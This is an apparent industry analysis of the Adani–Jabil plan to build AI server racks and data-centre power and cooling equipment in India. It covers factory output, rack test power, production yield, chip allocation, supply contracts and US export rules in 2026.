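NVIDIA has been taking over more of the work that comes before rack integration. For its earlier GB200 rack, it supplied manufacturers with a main board that already carried the key components, a stage Tom's Hardware places at about L7 or L8. J.P. Morgan expected NVIDIA to move to L10 with Vera Rubin and ship a finished, tested tray containing the processors, memory, network adapters, power hardware and cold plates. According to Tom's Hardware, such a tray probably accounts for 90% of a server's cost. Manufacturers would still build the outer chassis, fit power supplies and cooling units, add management software, and assemble and test the rack.

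Tom's Hardware stressed that this information was unofficial. Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said in November 2025 that it still handled the work and saw no major impact from the change, according to TrendForce (2025). Both accounts can be true, because NVIDIA would have to hire manufacturers to build its trays and Wistron could be one of them. Tom's Hardware guessed that Foxconn would be the main supplier, followed by Quanta and Wistron. Manufacturers outside that group would lose the tray work, and Jabil may well be one of them.

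Trays also need less assembly work than before. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin tray takes one minute to assemble, down from hours, because it has no internal cables, fans or hoses. Even if NVIDIA let a factory in India do this step, the factory would gain few jobs or skills from it. For NVIDIA racks, the venture would probably start with finished trays.

Racks with chips other than NVIDIA's could leave more of the work to the manufacturer. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips and the servers around them, and hire manufacturers to build the boards and trays. These custom servers are already a substantial business. *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) lists them among the products that supported Taiwanese server makers' revenue while Vera Rubin production was building up. If the partners want to make boards in India, a customer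 with its own chip would suit them better than one that buys NVIDIA's.

### Where an Indian factory could start

Adani Group and Jabil said in June that the racks, servers, storage and networking systems would be made using both SMT and "complex box-build processes". The factory would therefore do much more than bolt imported servers into cabinets, but the companies did not say which products would have locally made boards or whether board production would start when the factory opened. The table roughly compares three starting points, each including the work in the row above it.

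| Starting point | Equipment | Skills | Time to start | Local value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks from imported trays (L11) | Test bays with heavy power and coolant supplies, lifting gear, leak testers | Mechanical fitting, pipework, network fault-finding | Months, in a building with enough power | Labour, testing and perhaps cabinets and cables |
| Trays from imported boards (about L6 to L10) | Assembly stations and tray testers | Handling processors and cold plates, server firmware | Longer, because the customer must also approve the trays | Some metalwork and more labour |
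| Circuit boards as well | Solder printers, placement machines, ovens, X-ray inspection | Engineers who can tune the process for each board | Probably a year or more with new lines | The most, though chips and many bare boards would still come from abroad |

The venture will probably start with racks and add boards later. Board lines are expensive to leave idle, and it has no announced orders for them. Starting with racks would also give it the best chance of shipping something in Jabil's fiscal 2028, but little value would be added locally at first. If Tom's Hardware's estimate is about right, a factory that receives finished trays adds roughly the last tenth of a server's cost, and some of that would also be imported.

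Jabil's existing Indian operations could help the venture start producing boards sooner. Jabil's networking and communications revenue rose by more than 50% in the quarter that ended in May 2026, helped by growing production in India, according to LSEG's transcript of the June call. Network switches need dense, high-speed boards, so Jabil may already have suitable lines and engineers in the country. The venture could buy boards from those lines at first and install its own lines once it had steady orders.

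### Converting gigawatts into racks

The partners give the planned factory's size in gigawatts, but the number of racks it would need to finish each day depends on how much power each rack uses. At 130 kilowatts per rack, typical of the generation before Vera Rubin, one gigawatt is about 7,700 racks, or 26 a day over 300 working days. At 600 kilowatts per rack, it is about 1,670 racks, or five to six a day.

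The power draw of a Vera Rubin rack can be estimated from that of its GPUs. J.P. Morgan put one GPU at 1.4 kilowatts in the previous generation, Blackwell Ultra, and at 1.8 kilowatts in Vera Rubin, with a possible 2.3-kilowatt version. The 72 GPUs in a Blackwell Ultra rack draw about 101 kilowatts, roughly three quarters of the 130 to 140 kilowatts at which suppliers usually rate the whole rack. If GPUs account for the same share in Vera Rubin, the rack would draw about 173 kilowatts with the standard GPU and 221 with the more powerful one.

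| Rack | Power per rack | Racks per gigawatt | Racks per working day for one gigawatt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 130 kW | 7,700 | 26 |
| Vera Rubin, 1.8 kW GPUs | About 173 kW | 5,800 | 19 |
| Vera Rubin, 2.3 kW GPUs | About 221 kW | 4,500 | 15 |
| Kyber, early design | 600 kW | 1,670 | 5 to 6 |

Kyber is NVIDIA's planned successor to the current rack design, and the 600-kilowatt figure dates from 2025. NVIDIA showed a revised version in 2026, with 36 compute trays of four GPUs each, but did not restate its power needs, according to the engineer Glenn Lockwood, so the last row is a guess about a future product. For racks now shipping, 15 to 19 a day is the better range, and 200 kilowatts per rack, or 5,000 racks per gigawatt, is a convenient round number.

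"Multi-gigawatt" could describe factories with very different outputs because no time period is given. Three gigawatts a year, for example, would mean 50 racks of 200 kilowatts every working day, while the same total spread over five years would mean ten a day. It is also unclear what the phrase covers, since Odisha Diary's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil Sign MoU for 50:50 Data Centre Hardware Joint Venture* (2026) applies it to the whole "AI infrastructure platform", which also includes power and cooling equipment.

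Even the higher rate has precedents outside India. Supermicro, an American server maker, advertises worldwide production of 5,000 racks a month. Making a gigawatt of racks a year would require that many in a whole year. Supermicro does not say how many of its racks are dense AI racks, and less dense racks take much less work and testing.

A new plant also takes years to reach its planned output. Jabil is opening one in North Carolina, where Dastoor expected sales of about $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $3 billion in the third, starting in January 2027. If an Indian factory followed the same path, it would produce about a third as much in its first year as in its third. Any capacity figure the partners give for opening day may therefore overstate the factory's early output.

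### Electricity for the test hall

The power needed for testing depends on how long each rack runs at full load, which varies by customer and which manufacturers rarely publish. If each test lasted 48 hours, a 200-kilowatt rack would use 9,600 kilowatt-hours, and 5,000 racks would use 48 gigawatt-hours a year. About 17 racks would start testing each working day, so around 33 would be running at any time, together drawing 6.7 megawatts.

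The power per rack cancels out of this calculation, because a factory making more powerful racks needs fewer of them to reach a gigawatt. The average test load is the yearly output in gigawatts multiplied by the test time in days and divided by 300. A one-day test would need 3.3 megawatts for each gigawatt of yearly output, and a week-long test about 23. If one rack in four had to repeat the two-day test, the load would rise to 8.3 megawatts. Cooling pumps and conversion losses would add more, so a sensible allowance is about 10 megawatts for each gigawatt of yearly output.

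Test halls this large are unusual but not unheard of. Coconote's transcript of a promotional video describes a Supermicro facility with one megawatt of power for testing racks and clusters. That is enough to test five 200-kilowatt racks at once, or about 750 a year if each test takes two days. At that rate, the Indian factory would need nearly seven such halls for each gigawatt of yearly output, not counting repeat tests.

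Adani and many industrial estates could easily supply this power, so Adani's power business is a smaller advantage here than it might seem. Reliability is a better argument for its involvement, because a power interruption on the second day of a test can mean starting again. The load is also hard to serve because a rack's GPUs can go from idle to full power almost at once.

Nearly all the power used in testing becomes heat, which the factory must remove. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin to accept coolant at 45°C, so that in many climates outside air can cool the liquid without refrigeration. But outside air can only cool the liquid to within a few degrees of the air temperature, and summer afternoons in Ahmedabad can reach about 45°C. On such days, a factory in Gujarat would need extra cooling or have to test fewer racks.

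### How production fails

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that leaks, software bugs and faulty links between chips had delayed NVIDIA's GB200 racks before suppliers fixed the problems. Those suppliers included Foxconn and Wistron, which have built servers for decades. A new Indian workforce would benefit from their solutions but would still have to learn to apply them. A leak costs far more if it is found at the customer's site rather than at the factory.

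Small fault rates add up quickly in a machine this complicated. A Vera Rubin rack has 27 trays. If each has a 99% chance of working first time, and faults are independent, the chance that all 27 work is 0.99^27, or about 76%. Nearly one rack in four would need repair, even without faults in the pipes, power shelves or backplane. If each tray had a 99.9% chance, all 27 would work in about 97% of racks. The first-pass yield is the share of products that pass every test without repair. A low yield can halt a factory that seems to have plenty of capacity, because failed racks occupy the test bays that new ones need.

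New chip generations can undo progress on yield, and designs may change even after suppliers have begun to prepare. Wccftech reported a rumour that NVIDIA delayed Rubin production to redesign the heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat from the chip to the cold plate. Any delay could not have been very long, since the rack has now entered full production, but such a change can force manufacturers to recheck the fit and cooling of every tray.

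NVIDIA's Kyber rack is a more serious case. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that its midplane, a large circuit board that the trays plug into, was too difficult to make reliably. Quartz (2026) reported that this would delay Kyber by more than 12 months, from 2027 to 2028, and that shares in Asian suppliers fell on the news. NVIDIA had also considered linking two existing racks to get similar performance, but dropped the idea after cloud providers objected. That left it without a proven way to build systems larger than its current rack allows, according to James's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). NVIDIA denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed, according to Li's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (2026).

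The date matters to Adani and Jabil because it falls in or near Jabil's fiscal 2028, the venture's target. They could finish a factory for the current rack just as large customers moved to Kyber. A test bay with power and cooling for 220 kilowatts could not run a 600-kilowatt rack at full load, and the floor might have to carry more weight. The partners could reduce this risk by installing larger cables and pipes than they need at first. A delay to Kyber might even help them, because a new factory would learn faster on Vera Rubin, the third generation built on the same basic rack design, than on Kyber, whose main board is hard to make.

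A factory can also run short of work while customers wait for a new generation of racks. Lee describes how Taiwanese manufacturers filled this gap in 2026 with older NVIDIA racks, custom servers for Google and Amazon, and ordinary servers. They could do this because they had many products and customers. A new factory with one customer and one rack design would have little else to make, although the venture's power and cooling equipment might keep some staff busy.

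The venture will probably be at least as guarded about production as ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, so outsiders are unlikely to get figures that show whether it is going well. When ASUS said in November 2026 that it would ship more Vera Rubin racks that quarter, it gave no unit target, order count or customer names, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026).

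A power connection of 10 megawatts or more at the factory, with coolant pipes running to rows of test bays, would suggest output approaching a gigawatt a year, while one or two megawatts would fit a pilot line. Orders for solder printers and placement machines, or job advertisements for surface-mount technology (SMT) engineers, would show that the partners were preparing to make circuit boards. If there were no such orders or advertisements and complete servers were arriving from abroad, the factory would be doing final assembly.

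Production trouble is harder to detect because unsold racks and racks awaiting repair both appear in a manufacturer's accounts as inventory, which can also rise for harmless reasons. Jabil held 84 days of inventory at the end of May 2026, or 68 after customer deposits, against its target of 55 to 60. It said the excess was largely due to shipments of a couple of hundred million dollars of finished goods moving into the next quarter. The venture's inventory would not normally appear in Jabil's accounts, and the venture's own accounts in India would come out months later. A second large order from the same customer, placed after the first racks had run for some months, would be better evidence that the factory could build them reliably.

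## Making the power and cooling equipment

Adani and Jabil also plan to make the equipment that powers and cools AI racks. Most of it is older technology than the racks, and none of it needs an AI processor, so the venture could start with this equipment while it waits for chips and rack orders. Whether it should depends on what Jabil already knows how to make and how well other manufacturers already serve India.

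### From the grid to the chip

Large data centres take power from the grid at high voltage, in India often 132,000 or 220,000 volts. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so less energy is lost as heat in the wires. Transformers lower the voltage in steps. A transformer has two sets of wire windings on a steel core, and the ratio of turns between them sets the ratio of the voltages. The first transformers typically lower the supply to 33,000 or 11,000 volts, known as medium voltage, for distribution around the site. Smaller ones near the computer halls lower it to 415 volts, the normal supply for large Indian buildings.

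Switchgear sits on both sides of the transformers, in rows of steel cabinets. Its breakers must cut off a short circuit within a fraction of a second, when the current can be many times its normal level. Medium-voltage switchgear needs more insulation, while low-voltage switchgear must carry far more current. Hanley Energy Group, the power specialist Jabil bought, makes low-voltage boards rated at up to 5,000 amps, according to ABB, the Swiss company that supplies its breakers. At 415 volts, 5,000 amps is about 3.6 megawatts, enough for about 18 racks that draw 200 kilowatts each. At 11,000 volts, the same power needs only about 190 amps.

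Copper or aluminium busbars carry the current from the low-voltage switchgear along the rows of racks. They run in a protective casing that electricians can tap into where a rack needs power. Power distribution units divide the supply into smaller circuits, each with its own breaker and often its own meter. American units often contain a transformer too, because the usual 480-volt supply is too high for many servers. India's 415-volt supply gives about 240 volts on each phase, which servers accept directly, so Indian units can often be simpler. Batteries and diesel generators are also connected to the supply to keep the racks running when the grid fails.

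The power shelves in each rack supply direct current at about 50 volts, and small converters beside each processor lower the voltage to around one volt.

### From the chip to the outside air

Coolant picks up heat in the cold plates on the chips and flows to a coolant distribution unit. There, thin metal plates separate it from water in the building's cooling system, so heat passes between the two liquids but they never mix. This separation lets operators keep the liquid in the racks very clean and control its pressure closely. A unit from Trane Technologies (2026), an American cooling company, has a stainless steel heat exchanger, a control valve and two pumps that technicians can replace while the unit is running. The building's water carries the heat to cooling towers or to dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans.

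The flow a rack needs follows from a short formula:

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water's specific heat is about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Removing 130 kilowatts with water that warms by 10°C therefore requires a flow of 130 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or about 3.1 kilograms a second (about 187 litres a minute). Air warming by the same amount would have to flow through the cabinet at about 11 cubic metres a second, which is why the makers of these racks stopped using fans. Many operators add glycol to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, which raises the required flow by a few per cent.

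The table gives the formula's results for the rack sizes estimated earlier. The last column is based on a cooling unit of 1.8 megawatts, the maximum listed in Supermicro's *In-Row CDU*.

| Rack power | Water flow at a 10°C rise | Racks per cooling unit |
|---|---|---|
| 130 kW | 187 litres a minute | 13 |
| 173 kW | 248 litres a minute | 10 |
| 221 kW | 317 litres a minute | 8 |
| 600 kW | 861 litres a minute | 3 |

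Water flow rises in proportion to power, but the pressure needed to push the water through the same pipes rises roughly with the square of the flow. Going from 130 to 221 kilowatts therefore takes nearly three times the pressure and about five times the pumping power, unless the pipes are made wider. Letting the water warm by 20°C would halve the flow, but the last chips on the loop would run hotter.

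Higher rack power also leaves some products unable to cool the racks. Supermicro's *In-Rack CDU* gives a limit of 250 kilowatts for the company's smaller unit, which fits inside a rack. That is just about enough for the most powerful Vera Rubin rack, but not for a 600-kilowatt rack. The larger units are a safer product because a gigawatt of racks needs about 560 of them at 1.8 megawatts each, plus spares, whether the racks are large or small. Supplying a gigawatt a year would mean making about two units per working day, a much easier target than making 15 to 19 racks per working day.

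### The move to direct current

Distributing power inside the rack at about 50 volts is becoming impractical as racks use more power. A 200-kilowatt rack draws about 3,700 amps at 54 volts, and a 600-kilowatt rack would draw about 11,100, which would require a very heavy busbar. At 800 volts, the larger rack would draw 750 amps. NVIDIA therefore announced in 2025 that it would move to 800-volt direct current, starting in 2027 with its Kyber generation. Google, Meta and Microsoft have backed a similar design that uses two 400-volt conductors, one positive and one negative.

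Adoption of 800-volt direct current was still at an early stage in 2026. Vera Rubin racks, now in full production, still take alternating current through their power shelves. ABB says the industry is still evaluating direct current. Jerome McEvoy, who runs Hanley's low-voltage switchgear business, told ABB that Hanley would adapt "once the industry makes decisions on technical direction". Press reports suggest that Kyber has slipped to 2028, which NVIDIA denies. If it has, the first large orders for 800-volt equipment would arrive at about the time the Indian factory is supposed to open.

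How much equipment becomes obsolete depends on where the current is converted. The more cautious design uses a cabinet beside the racks to convert alternating current to 800-volt direct current, which eliminates only the power shelves. The more ambitious design uses one large converter near the edge of the site to supply a whole hall, which eliminates most of the low-voltage switchgear, power distribution units and battery systems built for alternating current. Solid-state transformers, which are converters based on power electronics, could eventually also replace the conventional transformer that feeds the hall.

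Breakers also have to change for direct current. Alternating current at India's 50 hertz drops to zero 100 times a second, which helps to put out the arc that forms when a breaker opens. Direct current never drops to zero in this way, so the breaker has to force the arc out. But a factory that cuts, bends, bolts and wires metal cabinets can make them for either kind of current, so the venture would lose designs and test certificates more than machinery.

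### Hanley and Mikros

Jabil completed its purchase of Hanley on 2 January 2026 for about $725 million, plus up to $58 million if revenue passes agreed thresholds, according to Jabil (2026). Jabil's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US regulator, lists a cash payment of $748 million. Hanley has 850 employees and 13 locations, and it designs, supplies, installs and commissions power systems from the grid to the rack. Its forecast first-year revenue was $350 million to $400 million, according to Evertiq's *Jabil to acquire Hanley Energy Group in 725m deal* (2025), or about 1% of Jabil's total.

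Factories were a small part of what Jabil bought. Of the $899 million of assets it recorded, $340 million was goodwill and $366 million was other intangibles, mostly customer relationships. The remaining $193 million covered everything else, including buildings, machines, inventory and unpaid customer bills. The plants are modest. Enterprise Ireland's *Hanley Energy announce 225 new jobs in the North-East* describes a new 70,000-square-foot site in Monaghan and an expansion in Dundalk. Hanley also leased 36,600 square feet in Virginia, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Irish data center power company Hanley Energy is expanding in Loudoun County*. Hanley would therefore contribute designs and experienced engineers to the Indian plan.

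When a large client asked for a complete range of low-voltage switchgear certified to both international (IEC) and American standards, Hanley delivered it in 11 months and won a contract with guaranteed volumes for ten years. This account comes from ABB, which uses it to promote its own breakers, but the timing is plausible. Indian standards for low-voltage switchgear largely follow the IEC ones, so using the existing designs might spare the venture most of that work. The venture would still depend on a breaker supplier, and ABB sells its own switchgear in India.

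Jabil made a much smaller purchase when it bought Mikros Technologies for $63 million on 1 October 2024. Mikros grew out of a cooling project for NASA and makes cold plates with very fine channels in Claremont, New Hampshire. Jabil says the plates can cool chips of more than 5,000 watts, over twice the power of the strongest Vera Rubin processor. If the trays for NVIDIA's racks arrive with cold plates already fitted, this may not help much with those racks, and Mikros would be more valuable for customers that design their own chips.

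Jabil already made power and cooling equipment before these purchases. Its *Data Center Infrastructure* lists switchgear, power distribution units, battery backup systems and coolant distribution units, and the company makes switchgear and heat exchangers in Memphis. The table compares the announced products with that record and relates them to the change to direct current.

| Product | Evidence that Jabil makes it | After a full move to 800-volt direct current |
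|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Conflicting | Needed unless solid-state versions replace them |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Strong | Needed |
| Low-voltage switchgear | Strong, especially through Hanley | Much less for alternating current |
| Busbars | None as a separate product | Needed, in versions approved for direct current |
| Power distribution units | Strong | Current designs largely obsolete |
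| Coolant distribution units | Good | Unaffected |

Transformers are the main doubt. In June, Dastoor included them among the equipment "we're building today in the U.S.", according to LSEG's transcript, but Jabil's product list omits them. He may have meant the small transformers inside power distribution units, which have little in common with the oil-filled ones at the edge of a data centre. Busbars are a smaller gap, since Jabil presumably fits them inside switchgear and racks, but neither partner appears to sell the long encased runs that carry power to a data hall. Adani Enterprises does not appear to make any of the six products in the table, though its copper business could supply the metal for busbars.

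### Starting with equipment instead of racks

Jabil's newest switchgear plant suggests that this could be a cheap and quick way to begin. In May 2026, Jabil and Siemens announced a 300,000-square-foot factory in Virginia, where Jabil would make medium-voltage switchgear to Siemens' designs. According to Evertiq's *Siemens taps Jabil to operate new switchgear facility in Virginia* (2026), they planned to spend $30 million on equipment, tooling and preparation, hire at least 350 people and start production that autumn. The $30 million is less than 5% of what Jabil normally invests in a year, but it does not seem to include the building. Siemens also brought a finished design and a well-known name, both of which the Indian venture would have to find.

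The shortage of electrical equipment varies a lot by product and is worst for large transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for one at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or about two and a half years. Large transformers are also the hardest product for a newcomer, since a factory needs winding specialists, ovens that dry the insulation under vacuum, and a high-voltage test hall. Buyers expect a transformer to last for decades and are wary of makers without a long record.

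Low-voltage switchgear and power distribution units are easier to make, so other companies are adding capacity fast. Eaton, a large American producer, expects to start making power distribution units at a 350,000-square-foot site in Virginia in 2027 (Panel Builder US, *Eaton Invests $50M+ in New Virginia Facility to Advance Grid-To-Chip AI Data*, 2026). Mission Critical Group opened a 266,000-square-foot switchgear factory in Pennsylvania in June 2026 (Transformer Technology, *Mission Critical Group Opens Pennsylvania Switchgear Manufacturing Facility*, 2026). The American shortage of these products might have eased by the time an Indian factory opened in Jabil's fiscal 2028.

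In India the venture would compete with companies that have made this equipment for decades. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, CG Power and the state-owned Bharat Heavy Electricals make large transformers there, as do Voltamp and Transformers and Rectifiers (India) in Gujarat, Adani's home state. Some already sell to data centres abroad. In January 2026, for example, CG Power announced an order worth about 9 billion rupees for a project in the United States. Siemens, ABB and Schneider Electric dominate much of the switchgear market and make their own breakers, so the venture might have to buy breakers, its most important component, from a competitor.

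Adani's power and transmission businesses also need transformers and switchgear, so they could be the venture's first buyers. But they can already order from makers with proven products, and would have little reason to switch unless the venture was cheaper or faster. Filling a large transformer order from Adani could even be a bad use of the venture's capital if it pushed an electronics manufacturer into heavy electrical engineering.

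Coolant distribution units look like the best opportunity. Jabil knows the technology, the market is young, and neither new racks nor direct current will make the larger units obsolete. Competition is growing here too. Flex, Jabil's rival in contract manufacturing, launched a rack-level unit in October 2025 and planned a larger one for April 2026, according to Electronics360's *Flex expands data center cooling portfolio with launch of Modular Rack-Level Coolant* (2025). Adani and Jabil would probably do best to start with cooling units and low-voltage switchgear, and buy transformers from an Indian maker.

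Test certificates would be an early sign of which products the partners had chosen. Indian buyers of switchgear and transformers usually want proof that a sample has passed a short-circuit test at an accredited laboratory, such as the government's Central Power Research Institute. If the venture obtained certificates for switchgear and began shipping it, the factory would have made progress, but there would still be little evidence of whether the partners could obtain AI processors or win rack orders.

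### Installation and commissioning

The October memorandum added commissioning to the plan. The industry commonly divides this work into five levels, which are unrelated to the L1–L12 scale for servers. Engineers first test each machine at the factory, then check it on arrival and after installation. Next they start it on its own, and then they test each complete system, such as the backup power. Finally they run the whole site together and deliberately cause failures, for instance by cutting the grid supply at full load. Before the racks arrive, they use load banks, large heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the computers will.

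Many faults appear only at this stage, even when every machine has passed its own test. A busbar joint with a slightly loose bolt causes no trouble at low current but overheats at full load, so technicians inspect the joints with thermal cameras. Loose joints matter more than they used to. McEvoy told ABB that a 4,000-amp board would once have run at about 2,800 amps, whereas AI data centre operators want to use nearly all of the rated capacity. Breakers may also have the wrong settings, so that a fault in one rack shuts down a whole row, or the generators may start correctly but fail to take over the load.

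Cooling faults leave little time to react. Suppose a 200-kilowatt rack and its nearby pipes hold 50 litres of water. If the pumps stop, that water warms by almost 1°C every second, and faster still inside the cold plates, so the processors must slow down or shut off within seconds. Trane's cooling unit can switch automatically between two power supplies, and a small energy store keeps its controller running during the switch. Commissioning engineers have to check that this works while the site's power is changing over. They also look for trapped air, leaking joints, and metal or dirt left in the building's pipes that can block filters and heat exchangers.

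Jabil has experience of this work through Hanley, but Hanley's 850 employees already serve customers in 34 markets, so the venture would need to train its own teams in India. With those teams, it could offer customers one company to hold responsible when the power, cooling and racks fail to work together. But Adani and Jabil might then have to answer for faults they did not cause, such as a bad weld by the customer's plumber. Customers often hold back part of the price until a site passes its final test, so the contracts would have to settle who pays while engineers trace the fault.

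## Obtaining chips and other imported parts

Many companies sell the parts for power and cooling equipment, but a factory making AI racks would depend on a few foreign suppliers. The compute tray probably accounts for most of a server's cost, and nearly all of the tray's parts would be imported. According to the June release, as reported by India Gazette, data protection law and India's focus on data sovereignty were increasing demand for domestically made hardware. Assembling racks in India might satisfy a buyer who wanted a local product, but the country would still depend on foreign chipmakers and be subject to American export law.

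### What India can supply

The AI processor is the hardest part to replace. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and feed it data much faster than ordinary memory can. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. The venture would buy processors with HBM already included, so a shortage of HBM would leave it short of processors.

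| Part | Main sources | What India can supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Nothing, and no plant under construction could make them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nothing |
| Ordinary memory and storage chips | The same three and a few others | Some, which Micron packages in Gujarat from imported wafers |
| Network chips | NVIDIA, Broadcom and Marvell, mostly through TSMC | Nothing |
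| Advanced circuit boards | Taiwan, China, Japan | Simpler boards now, denser ones from planned plants |
| Power and control chips | Europe, the United States, Japan, China | Possibly some, from Tata's plant in Gujarat |
| Cabinets, cables, pipes | Many countries | Most of them now |

Tata Electronics is building India's first large commercial chip plant at Dholera in Gujarat with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. The government originally hoped for first chips in December 2026. The plant's most advanced process will be 28 nanometres, which TSMC introduced in 2011, so it could supply chips that regulate power or control fans but not AI processors. Micron opened its Gujarat plant in February 2026 to package and test memory. CG Power has run a pilot packaging line in the state since August 2025, and Tata is building a packaging plant in Assam. AI processors need more difficult packaging, which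 joins the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base, and TSMC does most of that work itself.

Making circuit boards in India is more realistic. In October 2025, the government approved its first seven subsidised component projects, including a plant in Tamil Nadu where Kaynes, an Indian electronics manufacturer, would make dense multilayer boards. But a company that makes good boards for phones or cars may still need years to qualify to supply the thick boards used in AI servers. The venture could buy cabinets, cables and pipes in India from the start, and perhaps some boards by the end of the decade.

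### Who gets the processors

When processors are scarce, the chip designer decides who gets them, usually long before a factory receives any. A large cloud company forecasts its needs a year or more ahead and commits to buying. NVIDIA reserves production at TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from its suppliers, then divides the expected output among its customers. The cloud company chooses a manufacturer to build its racks, and NVIDIA ships the chips or trays to that manufacturer. In its annual reports, NVIDIA distinguishes direct customers, such as server manufacturers, from the cloud companies that buy through them. A manufacturer may therefore place the order without any say in how many processors it gets.

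Google and Amazon have more control over their own chips. They order the chips directly or through design partners, and can send them to any factory they have approved.

Dastoor described the same system in June. According to LSEG's transcript, he said talks with suppliers were now more about access, allocation and long-term commitments than price, and that hyperscalers and Jabil's other large customers "get more than their fair share" of scarce components. Jabil's buying power would help the venture get ordinary parts, but the customer's position matters more for processors. Winning a hyperscaler's order would therefore probably solve most of the allocation problem.

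Adani could help obtain chips if the racks were for its own data centres. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that weren't ready. A developer with a finished building and a working grid connection therefore has a better claim to chips than one with only a plan. But many of Adani's tenants would bring their own computers, and those tenants would hold the chip allocation and choose the manufacturer.

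### Consignment and turnkey supply

Under consignment, the customer buys and owns the costly parts and pays the venture only for its work and other materials. Under a turnkey contract, the venture buys everything and sells the finished rack. In a common compromise, the manufacturer buys the processors at a price the customer negotiated, and the customer promises to take them.

| Question | Consignment | Turnkey |
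|---|---|---|
| Who holds the processor allocation? | The customer | The venture, or the customer on its behalf |
| Who pays for the stock? | The customer | The venture, less any deposits |
| Who loses if a new design replaces the old one? | The customer | The venture, unless the customer has agreed to pay |
| Who loses if the factory damages a part? | Usually the venture | The venture |
| Who must vet the final buyer? | Mainly the customer and chip supplier | Mainly the venture |

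Turnkey supply would need a lot of cash. If each rack contained $3 million of parts, roughly the price often quoted for NVIDIA's earlier GB200 rack, making a gigawatt of racks a year, or 5,000 racks, would use $15 billion of parts. Holding 60 days' worth, the top of Jabil's target range, would tie up about $2.5 billion. Jabil had $1.4 billion in cash at the end of May 2026. The partners would have to borrow, obtain larger deposits or turn the stock over much faster.

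That stock can also lose value quickly when a new generation of chips arrives. A 20% drop would cost the two parents about $500 million between them. Contracts usually make customers pay for parts that the manufacturer ordered to meet their forecasts, so the venture would be most exposed if it bought parts before it had firm orders or if a customer ran out of money. A young AI cloud company is more likely than a hyperscaler to run out of money.

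Consignment removes most of this risk, but the venture could still damage the customer's parts. If it earned $100,000 for integrating each rack and a leak ruined $3 million of parts, the loss would equal its fees from 30 racks. Insurance might cover some of the loss, though an insurer would want evidence that the factory could control leaks.

Jabil has used both models. Earlier this decade it moved some components for its cloud customers from purchase and resale to consignment, which lowered its reported revenue. Consignment would suit its policy of keeping capital needs low, and hyperscalers can easily finance their own chips. The venture would probably need turnkey contracts to serve smaller Indian buyers, who may have neither a chip allocation nor the staff to buy hundreds of parts. Adding that business would be safer once the factory had steady orders.

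### American export rules in December 2026

American export law covers NVIDIA's processors even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under a provision in the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, advanced chips made abroad with American technology remain under US export controls worldwide, even when built into a computer. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule but kept this provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Assembling NVIDIA racks in India would therefore not exempt the venture's exports from US controls.

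The current rules are fairly favourable to India. The diffusion rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and limited how many India could import, but BIS never enforced it. The remaining licence requirements depend mainly on the destination, the buyer's parent company and the use. They cover destinations on three American lists of countries that raise security concerns (Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5) and five other countries that BIS named in November. India is not on any of these lists or among the five.

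| Movement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Processors or trays into India for a company without a Chinese parent | No licence because of the destination |
| Assembly and testing in India | No separate licence |
| Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even in India | Licence required |
| Racks from India to the United States, Japan or most of Europe | No licence because of the destination |
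| Racks from India to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller files reports |
| Racks from India to the United Arab Emirates | Licence required, with exceptions |
| Racks from India to China | Licence required |

Separate bans on sanctioned buyers and military uses still apply. Exporters of advanced chips must also check whether a buyer has a Chinese parent company. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that they need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, just as they do to supply the parent. The requirement dates from November 2023 and also covers companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes.

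The Gulf is an obvious export market for an Indian factory, but the United States still requires licences for advanced chips sent to the Emirates, with some exceptions. BIS (2026) kept this requirement even as it moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, which contains America's closest trading partners and has included India since 2018. India's membership of the group therefore does not guarantee that its own exemption will last.

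China is a less promising market for racks from India. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider some applications to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the new policy as covering exports from the United States, subject to conditions such as independent American testing, so the venture could not count on it for racks shipped from India.

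### The rule of 19 November 2026

The newest restrictions concern Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres outside China. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies.

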